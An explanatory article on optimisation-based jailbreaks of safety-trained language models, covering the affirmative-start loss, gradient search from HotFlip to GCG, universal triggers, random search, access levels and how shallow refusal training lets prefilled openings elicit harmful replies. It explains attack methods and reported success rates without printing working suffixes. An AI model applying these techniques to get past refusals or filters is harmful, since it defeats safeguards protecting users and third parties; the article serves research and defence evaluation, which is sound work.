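# Optimisation-based jailbreak attacks on language models: objectives, gradient search and random search

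## Language models, refusals and what an attacker can see

An optimisation-based jailbreak is an attack on a safety-trained language model in which a search algorithm writes part of the input. The attacker picks a number to optimise, usually the probability that the model's reply begins with words of agreement. The algorithm then edits the input until that probability is high, and the attacker hopes the model will go on to answer a request it would normally refuse. The resulting text often makes little sense to a reader.

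Most of the research builds on two methods. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the model's weights to decide which parts of the input to change. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used random search, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it doesn't need the weights.

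### Tokens and the probability of a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers fix the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training. Most use byte-pair encoding, which finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, merges it into a new symbol and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives an example. The most common pair in the string abcababc is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. On a large body of English text, the same procedure gives most common words their own token and leaves rarer words in pieces.

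Vocabulary size varies between models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 models, the targets of much early attack research. *AdaptBPE* (2026) gives about 128,000 for Llama 3.

From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. These probabilities add up to 1 and make up the next-token distribution. The software running the model picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Since a reply grows one token at a time, its probability is a product. With x for the input and y₁ to yₖ for the tokens of the reply:

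p(y₁, y₂, …, yₖ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Suppose a user asks for a name for a grey cat. The model gives probability 0.6 to "Sure" as the first token, 0.9 to a comma after it and 0.5 to "here" after that. The reply then opens with "Sure, here" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27. Long products become too small to handle easily, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The log-probabilities of the three tokens are −0.51, −0.11 and −0.69, and their sum is −1.31. Reversing the sign gives a loss of 1.31, which is the number a search tries to lower. The loss would reach zero only if the model were certain to open with those words.

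An attacker who can read these probabilities can get every factor in the product by running the model once over the input and the chosen opening together. A search can therefore score a candidate input with a single run, even when the model is still very unlikely to produce the opening.

### How training produces refusals

Touvron and colleagues first trained Llama 2 to predict text, using 2 trillion tokens from public sources. Text collected on that scale includes objectionable material, and a model trained only to predict it will reproduce some of that material. Developers therefore train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the first model to produce replies that the second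 model scores highly.

This later training produces refusals. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe refusal training as a fine-tuning phase that guides a model towards replies people judge safe and towards declining potentially harmful requests. In a mild example from Touvron and colleagues, a user asks for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast. The reply begins "I'm sorry, but I cannot comply with that request" and suggests constructive feedback instead.

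A refusal is therefore a likely reply, and the model has no separate mechanism that enforces it. Training makes an apologetic opening more likely and an agreeable one less likely, but not impossible. Zou and colleagues cite a conjecture by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that any training which weakens a behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to adversarial prompts. Commercial services may also put filters around the model, which an attack on the service must get past too.

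The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's outputs. The attacker is the model's user. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email or web page that the model will read for a user.

The user controls only part of what the model reads. A chat application surrounds each message with its own instructions and special tokens that mark whose turn it is. The attacker cannot alter the tokens between the message and the reply, so an adversarial string has to influence the reply despite them.

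Newer models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably than those of 2023. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared defences on two recent small models under nine attacks and concluded that a model that behaves well on plain requests is not necessarily robust to jailbreaks.

### Why text is harder to search than images

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a neural network behave incorrectly. Researchers studied these inputs first and most heavily in image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can change the label the network assigns. The standard tool is the gradient, which estimates how the loss will change if each part of the input changes slightly. Because pixel values are close to continuous, the attacker can adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recompute the gradient and repeat.

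An attacker cannot change a token slightly, only keep it or replace it with another, and the effect of a replacement can be large and hard to predict. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gradients can be computed with respect to those numbers. But a slight change to the embedding of "cat" generally produces one that corresponds to no token. Zou and colleagues found it relatively trivial to attack a model by adjusting embeddings directly. The resulting embeddings typically match no text, however, so an attacker cannot submit them to public services, which accept only text.

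An attacker also cannot try every possible suffix. The standard GCG experiments left 20 tokens free. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000²⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁹⁰, and with Llama 3's larger vocabulary there are about 10¹⁰². A GCG run of 500 steps with 512 candidates each tests 256,000 strings, which is roughly two in every 10⁸⁵ for the smaller vocabulary. With that vocabulary, about 640,000 strings differ from a given suffix in a single token, so the run could not test even all of those.

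Text is also harder to attack than images because the gradient is less informative. It gives reliable directions for small steps in an image, but at best a rough estimate of what swapping a whole token will do in text. Images are therefore the easier target even though a greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions, far more than the suffix.

Shortly before GCG, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether text attacks could find inputs that were known to exist. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, they set cases on GPT-2, a small early model, where the attacker had to make the model produce a particular rare token. They had already found a working input for each case by brute force, so any failure was due to the search. ARCA, the stronger of the two text attacks they tried, solved 11.1% of the cases, and 30.6% when it had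 ten times as many tokens it could choose. When they instead optimised images against models that accept both images and text, they got the toxic output they wanted every time.

"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" cautiously concluded that failed text attacks did not prove that the models were safe, and conjectured that a better search would succeed. GCG confirmed the conjecture within the year.

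### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

The searches an attacker can run depend on what the model's owner reveals. The examples in the table are based on the access Andriushchenko and colleagues had to each model in 2024.

| Access | What the attacker obtains | Search it permits | Examples from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, internal states, gradients | Gradient methods such as GCG, and everything below | Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma |
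| Grey-box | Reply text and output probabilities | Random search and other gradient-free methods that follow a score | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Black-box | Reply text only | Reuse of inputs found on another model; trial and error guided by the replies | Claude 2, Claude 3 |

Researchers do not agree on these names. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses "grey-box" as the table does, for an attacker who sees token log-probabilities but not weights or gradients. NIST applies the term to any partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues call access to output scores a form of black-box access in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). A paper may therefore call an attack black-box even though the attacker could see probabilities.

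Grey-box access often gives an attacker only some of the model's token probabilities. *TASO* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens, out of a vocabulary many times larger. An attacker whose search tracks the probability of one particular opening word cannot measure it when that word is missing from the list.

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can still use gradient methods indirectly, by optimising a suffix on an openly available model and then trying it on the closed one. Researchers call this transfer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) assumes that its attacker cannot use white-box methods, but because of transfer it still tests the prompts those methods produce.

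Benchmarks also have to specify how much access the attacker has. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes an outsider who submits one prompt, reads one reply and cannot see the weights, the system prompt or the filters. A good score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model resists jailbreaks by ordinary users of a deployed service than by an attacker who has the weights and can run thousands of trials.

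### Optimised, hand-written and model-written jailbreaks

People wrote jailbreaks by hand before anyone automated the work. They typically set up a role or a fiction in which compliance seems expected, or put the request into an encoding or language that the safety training covered poorly. Writing these prompts takes ingenuity, but the writer needs only a chat window.

Other attacks use a second language model to write the prompts. It proposes a new wording of the request, the target model replies, and a judge (a person, rule or model that decides whether a reply counts as harmful compliance) scores the reply. The attacking model then uses the score to revise its wording. The prompts usually remain readable, and the attacker again needs only query access.

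An optimisation-based attack usually leaves the request unchanged and edits the tokens around it, most often in an adversarial suffix, a string added after the request. It selects changes using a numerical objective computed from the model's output, whether or not the resulting text is meaningful.

The types of attack overlap. Andriushchenko and colleagues put a hand-written template around the suffix that random search improves, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo the template alone succeeded on every test request. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks differently, sorting 17 of them into six classes. It groups GCG with attacks that use a second language model, because both respond to feedback, and places random search among methods that start from a human-written seed.

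Nasr and colleagues observed in 2025 that automated attacks on language models were slow and expensive, needed extensive tuning, and routinely did worse than expert humans. By contrast, simple algorithms broke the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than people could.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. ASR means little without a baseline. When Chu and colleagues put their forbidden questions to Llama 3 with no attack, the judge counted 39% of the replies as successes.

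### Why researchers publish attacks

Carlini and colleagues say adversarial examples are worth studying both to measure how a system holds up against real adversaries and to learn its worst-case behaviour, which matters even where nobody expects an attack. They describe the end goal as better evaluation of defences, and later results support the need for it. Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. A developer who tested only against a fixed list of old jailbreaks could have kept trusting those original figures.

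Publishing an attack also helps people who want the harmful answers, as Zou and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. Before releasing their paper, they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They left complete adversarial prompts out of the text but made their code public. They argued that the techniques were straightforward, had appeared in similar forms before, and would be within reach of "any dedicated team". Hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so they judged the added harm to be small for the time being.

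That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it has limits. Advance notice lets a company block particular strings, and Zou and colleagues expected their printed examples to stop working. But the code can still generate new strings, and they were unsure whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness. They also expected the risk to grow as language models began to act on their own. Mia and colleagues now describe models that increasingly plan, call tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

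It is harder to establish how much published methods help actual attackers. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. The case suggests that attackers use the simplest method that works, although a phishing detector is very different from a chat model.

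## HotFlip and attacks on text classifiers

The gradient search in GCG developed from earlier attacks on text classifiers. A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". An attacker edits the text so that the classifier mislabels it but a human reader would still label it correctly. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, credit Papernot and colleagues (2016) with the first attacks of this kind. Papernot and colleagues picked replacement words at random, so the edited sentences lost their meaning and grammar.

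*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the classifier's gradient to pick the replacements. Its method of estimating how a swap will change the loss is still the core of GCG.

### How HotFlip estimates the effect of a swap

Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly attacked classifiers that read text one character at a time. Such a classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the given character is 1 and the rest are 0. In an alphabet of only a, b and c, the letter b is (0, 1, 0).

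Swapping one character for another changes the old character's entry from 1 to 0 and the new character's entry from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this swap a flip. It is equivalent to adding a vector to the input that has −1 in the old character's place, +1 in the new character's place and 0 everywhere else.

The attacker wants to raise J(x, y), the classifier's loss on the text x with correct label y. This loss is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of J has an entry for every character of the alphabet at every position, including all the characters that are not there. Multiplying the gradient by the flip vector removes everything except two entries. For a flip from character a to character b at one position:

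estimated change in J = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

The estimated change in loss is the gradient entry for the new character minus the entry for the old one. Suppose that at the first position of the word "cat", the gradient entry is 0.2 for "c" and 0.9 for "k". Changing "c" to "k" should raise the loss by about 0.7. A letter with an entry of 0.5 would raise it by about 0.3, and one with an entry of −0.1 would lower it by about 0.3. The attacker calculates this difference for every character at every position and picks the change with the largest result.

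The estimate is rough because a flip moves two entries the whole distance between 0 and 1. The true rise in the example might be 0.4, or the loss might even fall. But the method is fast. A forward pass runs the model on a text to get the loss, and a backward pass works back through the model to get the gradient. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible flips, so measuring each one exactly would take 13,800 forward passes. HotFlip ranks them all after one forward pass and one backward pass.

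The same calculation works for insertions and deletions. Inserting a character shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, so the attacker treats it as a flip at each affected position and adds up the estimates. An insertion near the start of a long word involves many flips, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the total by √(2N), where N is the number of flips, to make edits of different sizes comparable.

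### Searching for several changes

An attack usually needs more than one change, and the best second change depends on the first. A greedy search applies the flip with the highest estimate, recomputes the gradient on the edited text and repeats. A beam search keeps several partly edited texts at each step, so a flip that looks second-best at the start can still lead to the best result. It scores a sequence of changes by adding their estimates, each computed on the text as edited so far:

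score(c₁, c₂, c₃) = ∂J(x₀)/∂c₁ + ∂J(x₁)/∂c₂ + ∂J(x₂)/∂c₃

Here x₀ is the original text, x₁ is the text after change c₁, and x₂ is the text after c₁ and c₂.

A search that keeps b texts and allows r changes needs on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring every possible change exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. For the 200-character text, with 10 texts kept and 20 changes allowed, the search needs about 200 passes of each kind, while exact measurement would need 2.8 million forward passes.

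### What the HotFlip experiments found

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on AG's News, a dataset of news items in four categories: World, Sports, Business, and Science/Technology. The search kept 10 texts at a time and could change up to 10% of the characters. Each change had to produce a string outside the classifier's vocabulary, because turning one real word into another is more likely to alter the meaning.

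The beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when success required a wrong label with a confidence of 0.9. At a confidence of 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Greedy search did less well, especially at high confidence, and random character changes made without the gradient did worse than either. In one case, changing a single letter in the word "mood" in a report on the centenary of Soweto, a South African township, switched the classifier's label from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence.

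The edits barely affected people's accuracy. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave crowd workers 600 news items, half of which had been edited so that the classifier mislabelled them. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the edited ones.

A character-level classifier builds an internal representation for any spelling, even of a nonexistent word, and a small change in spelling can change that representation greatly. When one letter of "local" was changed, the closest words in the classifier's representation included "moral" and "coral" but not "local". Classifiers that read whole words are less vulnerable because they treat all unknown words alike.

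Attacking a word-level classifier is harder because replacing a word often changes the sentence's meaning. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". Under these rules, they produced only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, from 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. One example replaced "nice" with "wonderful" in a scathing review.

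Other researchers reported far higher success with word swaps, partly because they were less strict about preserving meaning. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether the edits made by two leading synonym attacks preserved the meaning. The average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70, on a scale where 4 meant "agree". When they tightened one attack's rules to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that a large share of the replacements made by four widely used substitution methods were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Strict rules therefore probably explain much of the low count for HotFlip's word-level attack.

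Morris and colleagues also found that loose constraints could make a less effective search look better. When two attacks had to follow the same constraints, the one with the higher published success rate had the less effective search.

### Training on HotFlip examples

Because HotFlip is fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could generate attacks while training a classifier and teach it to label them correctly, a method called adversarial training. They compared it with ordinary training and with two ways of altering the training text that needed less computation.

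| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With noise added to the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With HotFlip changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's edits produced the most robust classifier and the most accurate one on clean text. Training on random edits hardly helped, so the benefit came from choosing damaging edits rather than just from showing the classifier misspelt words. The attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, which Ebrahimi and colleagues considered unacceptable. They blamed a mismatch between training and testing. To save time, they had generated the training examples by applying all the most promising flips at once after a single backward pass, while the test attack used the full beam search.

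### Universal triggers

HotFlip needs a new search for every text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched instead for a universal adversarial trigger, a short string that would work on any input from a dataset. Once someone has found a trigger, anyone can add it to a text without access to the model.

Wallace and colleagues also changed the objective. HotFlip raises the loss on the correct label and leaves open which wrong label the classifier will choose. They picked the wrong label in advance and lowered the loss on it, averaged over the dataset:

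minimise E[ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ] over the trigger t_adv

Here t is an input, f is the model, ỹ is the label the attacker wants, L is the loss and E is the average over inputs.

The search begins with a placeholder, such as the word "the" repeated, and attaches it to a batch of inputs. It computes the gradient with respect to the embedding of each trigger token and averages it over the batch. For every token in the vocabulary, it then estimates what a swap would do:

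estimated change in loss = (embedding of new token − embedding of old token) · gradient

This is HotFlip's formula in another form. A model turns a one-hot vector into an embedding by looking up one row of a table, so each entry of the one-hot gradient equals the dot product of the corresponding token's embedding and the embedding gradient. After ranking the tokens, the search computes the actual loss for the top candidates at each position and keeps the best combinations.

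Wallace and colleagues used three trigger words to cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, even though they barred words that express sentiment. The effect was larger on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, adding one word to the second sentence reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%.

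Much of the SNLI result came from a flaw in the data. Certain words appear mostly in sentences with one label, and models learn to rely on them. The most effective trigger, "nobody", was also the word most strongly associated with contradiction. Wallace and colleagues then added words strongly associated with a label, without running a search, and this reduced one model's accuracy to between 1.45% and 3.77%. Reliance on the same words may also explain why the triggers worked on a model not used in the search, since it was trained on the same dataset.

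Wallace and colleagues then applied the method to text generation, searching for a six-token trigger that would make GPT-2 write racist text whatever the user had typed. No single sentence would naturally continue every input, so they wrote 30 racist statements and searched for a trigger that made such statements more likely. They read 100 samples of the output and classed 63 as explicitly racist. The trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 three times the size, where they classed 58% of samples as explicitly racist. GPT-2 had no safety training, so the trigger did not have to overcome refusals.

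Triggers have not worked equally well on every kind of model. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) found that they had little effect on sequence-to-sequence models, which convert one text into another, as in translation. HotFlip swaps chosen for each input did much more damage to these models.

### AutoPrompt

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the trigger search to study what masked language models, which fill in blanks in a text, had learned from training, rather than to attack them. One way to test such a model on sentiment is to give it a film review followed by an unfinished sentence, and see whether it completes the sentence with a favourable or an unfavourable word. The result depends heavily on the sentence's wording, and a poor prompt can make a capable model perform badly, so *AutoPrompt* used the search to choose the words.

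At each step, AutoPrompt takes one trigger token and uses the gradient to estimate which k replacements are most promising. It then runs the model once with each of them and keeps the one that gives the correct answers the highest probability. On a standard set of film reviews, the resulting prompts were more accurate than hand-written ones for both models tested, raising accuracy from 85.2% to 91.4% for RoBERTa and from 63.2% to 82.3% for BERT. The best prompt for RoBERTa made no sense as English, much like the suffixes that GCG later produced.

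Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much the exact check contributes. They replaced up to 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages, at random positions, to raise GPT-2's loss, which was 3.92 on the original text. Considering only the top-ranked token at each position raised the loss to 8.91, and testing the 100 top-ranked tokens raised it to 11.65. Each extra candidate added less as the shortlist grew, from about 0.22 for the first few to 0.01 beyond the fiftieth. The gradient also helped, since the loss reached 11.03 with a shortlist of 50, compared with 8.52 for random tokens at the same positions. Guided swaps also did more damage than random ones on the other five models tested.

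Shin and colleagues remarked that their method would extend easily to models that write from left to right, but making it work against safety-trained chat models turned out to be difficult. Carlini and colleagues tried to make models produce a short toxic phrase by using ARCA, a stronger relative of these searches, to choose 30 free tokens. With the free tokens after the user's question, the attack succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, 61% on a chat version of LLaMA without safety training, and 8% on Vicuna, a version fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. Moving the free tokens in front of the question cut the success rate on the LLaMA chat model to 2%.

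Their brute-force tests on GPT-2 showed that a weak search could cause such failures even when working inputs existed. In GCG, Zou and colleagues kept the one-hot gradient and the exact check but considered swaps at every position in each step, instead of one position at a time.

### How attacks on chat models differ

GCG estimates the effect of a swap the same way HotFlip does, but attacks on chat models have different goals from attacks on classifiers, and researchers measure their success differently.

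| | Text classifier | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the search | Raise the loss on the correct label, or lower it on a chosen wrong one | Lower the loss on a chosen reply opening |
| Possible outputs | A few labels | Countless replies |
| Limits on the edit | The text should keep its meaning | The request stays as it is, and the suffix can be any string |
| Test of success | Compare the label with the correct one | A judge assesses the reply |

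For a classifier, the loss measures almost exactly what the attacker wants to change. With two labels, the attack succeeds once the loss on the correct one exceeds 0.69, because the classifier then gives that label a probability below one half. In an attack on a chat model, a low loss means only that the reply will probably open with the chosen words, and the rest may still be useless or a refusal.

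Attacks on classifiers and jailbreaks place different limits on the edit because they aim for different kinds of mistake. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the right answer for a classifier depends on the input. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog changes the correct label, so researchers have to require that the input stays essentially the same. A harmful reply is a failure whatever the user typed, so the attacker doesn't have to keep a suffix short, grammatical or inconspicuous. This makes the attacker's task easier, but it also removes the common limit that let researchers compare attacks on classifiers fairly.

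Judging whether a reply is harmful introduces further errors. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. A defence can also score almost perfectly by filtering replies with a model similar to the judge, because the judge then misses the same harmful replies as the filter. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers differ in what they train their models to refuse. For instance, some benchmarks treat reproducing copyrighted text as a safety failure, but some models are not trained to refuse it and will do it without any attack.

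Researchers could also use unrestricted attacks to check their tests of defences for image classifiers. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always fool the classifier by replacing the whole image, so if a defence appeared to survive, the test was faulty. Schwinn and colleagues observe that this check does not carry over to chat models, because in 2025 even unrestricted automated attacks could not break them without considerable manual effort.

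Clear definitions helped researchers tell when a defence had failed, but they did not make classifiers secure. Rando and colleagues say that resisting small changes to images, which they call a "toy" problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attack language models that output a score, including reward models, which developers use during training to predict which replies people will prefer. An attack on a reward model succeeds if editing a reply that people rejected raises its score above that of the reply they chose, so measuring success doesn't require a definition of harm. With up to 512 steps per attack, HotFlip succeeded 95.3% of the time against an ordinary reward model and 68.3% of the time against one trained on HotFlip examples. Training on HotFlip examples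 did little against a different attack, which inserts an unrelated sentence into a good reply and succeeds if the score rises at all. It reduced that attack's success rate from 2.33% to 2.04%, whereas training on inserted sentences reduced it to 0.03%.

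## The affirmative-start objective and why it works

GCG is designed to make a model likely to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement, called the target prefix. This aim is called the affirmative-start objective.

### The loss and a worked example

Write x for the request, q for the suffix and y₁ to yₖ for the tokens of the target prefix. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target prefix given the request and the suffix:

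L(q) = −log p(y₁, …, yₖ | x, q)

Zou and colleagues define the loss in this form. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, write it as a sum with one term for each token:

L(q) = −[log p(y₁ | x, q) + log p(y₂ | x, q, y₁) + … + log p(yₖ | x, q, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

The search changes only q, and everything else stays fixed.

Suppose a user asks for a limerick about a teapot and the target prefix is "Sure, here". The model would normally start with the poem itself, so it gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.02. A search then finds a suffix that makes all three tokens of the prefix more likely.

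| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| , | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| here | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Whole prefix | 0.014 | 4.24 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The first token accounts for 3.91 of the original loss of 4.24 and about 95% of the improvement. Once a reply has begun with "Sure", the comma and "here" are likely anyway, so the search can do little to reduce their loss.

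At a loss of 0.67, about half of all replies would open with the target prefix if the software sampled tokens according to their probabilities. If it always picked the most likely token, every reply would, because each of the three tokens now has a probability above one half. An attack can therefore succeed well before the loss reaches zero.

### Why the target is a phrase that repeats the request

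Zou and colleagues considered making the model reproduce a complete harmful answer word for word. But a request usually has many suitable answers, and the model may be far more likely to give one other than the attacker's target. The loss would penalise a suffix that led to such an answer, even if it was equally useful. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work on many. They kept word-for-word reproduction as a separate stress test, with target strings of 3 to 44 tokens.

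The loss could instead cover only the first token, which Carlini and colleagues had often found sufficient in their image attacks. In a text attack, however, the suffix could lower this loss by changing the subject. Zou and colleagues give the example of a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke. The reply might well open with "Sure", but a joke would follow. In the teapot example, the first token carries 92% of the loss, so a search that targeted only that token would appear nearly complete regardless of the rest of the reply.

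They therefore chose a target prefix that begins with an affirmative word and then repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is a limerick about a teapot". A suffix that changes the subject now scores badly, because it makes the words "limerick about a teapot" unlikely.

The idea came from hand-written jailbreaks that told the model how to begin its response. Asking for such an opening achieved little on the commercial models of 2023, so attackers needed another way to make it likely. When Zou and colleagues added the instruction to 388 harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4. The rate stayed at zero on two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2.

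### From an agreeable opening to a harmful answer

The case for the objective is a short argument:

1. A search can find a suffix that makes the target prefix likely.
2. A model that has opened with agreement tends to go on and answer the request.
3. A suffix found by the search will therefore tend to make the model answer.

GCG's results are the main evidence that the search can succeed. A model's tendency to continue from an affirmative start needs separate evidence, because a successful suffix might work for another reason, such as by obscuring the request. Researchers can test this tendency without a search by prefilling, which means writing the first tokens of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, since they control all the text the model reads.

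Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment. Their tests used 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged the replies.

The safety-trained models usually opened their replies with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a version of Google's Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

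Qi and colleagues then prefilled refusals in base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not to refuse. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The other four refusal openings they tested left between 5.4% and 16.4% of its replies harmful. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" also reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model with no safety training can therefore look almost as safe as a trained one when its replies have to start with a refusal. In ordinary text, people rarely start to refuse something and then do it, so a model can learn to continue a refusal from text prediction alone.

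Prefilling could also have the opposite effect, making harmful replies more likely. Qi and colleagues took harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and used the first few tokens of each to start Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply. Without prefilling, the model produced almost no harmful replies. With 5 tokens, 42.1% of its replies were harmful, rising to 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

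These results support the claim that models tend to continue a reply as they began it, but even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, 43% of replies did not count as harmful. The experiment also differs from a suffix attack because the prefilled tokens came from harmful answers, which give the model more to build on than a phrase of agreement, and because the input contained no string of odd tokens that might affect the rest of the reply.

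### Measuring how deep safety training goes

To see where safety training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model, token by token. They gave both models the same harmful instruction and the same part of a harmful answer, then measured how much their next-token distributions differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums over every token v in the vocabulary:

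KL = Σ p_trained(v) × log [p_trained(v) / p_base(v)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. For example, with a vocabulary of just two tokens, "I" and "Sure", if the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and the base model gives 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is about 1.09. At a later position where both models give 0.9 and 0.1, it is zero.

For both Llama and Gemma, the trained model's next-token predictions diverged from the base model's much more at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than at later ones, where the predictions were similar.

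Qi and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. Training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The whole answer would then have zero probability, so the model would pass any test that only sent it harmful requests. But anyone who could supply the first token would get the rest every time.

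Their fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the early tokens matter. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in its predictions for the first few tokens. They then repeated the attack with a training objective that strongly limited changes to the predictions for the first five tokens and only weakly limited changes to the rest. The rate after full training was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence than the KL comparison because it tested the effect of limiting changes to the early tokens, while the KL comparison only shows where the models differ.

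Shallow alignment seems to explain a good part of why suffix attacks such as GCG work, but probably not all of it. Extra training that taught the model to return to a refusal partway through a reply cut GCG's success rate on the same instructions from 36.5% to 18.4%.

### Why training produces this pattern

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the examples models see in training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates replies written by people, who do not naturally write replies that start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer, so training has almost no chance to correct what would come next.

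Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that even training on a complete refusal teaches a model little beyond the first few words. In supervised fine-tuning, the correction to the right token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives that token. An "I" with a probability of 0.02 at the start of a refusal gets a correction of 0.98, while a later word with a probability of 0.9 gets only 0.1. A base model can already continue a refusal once it has started, so most of the learning happens at the start.

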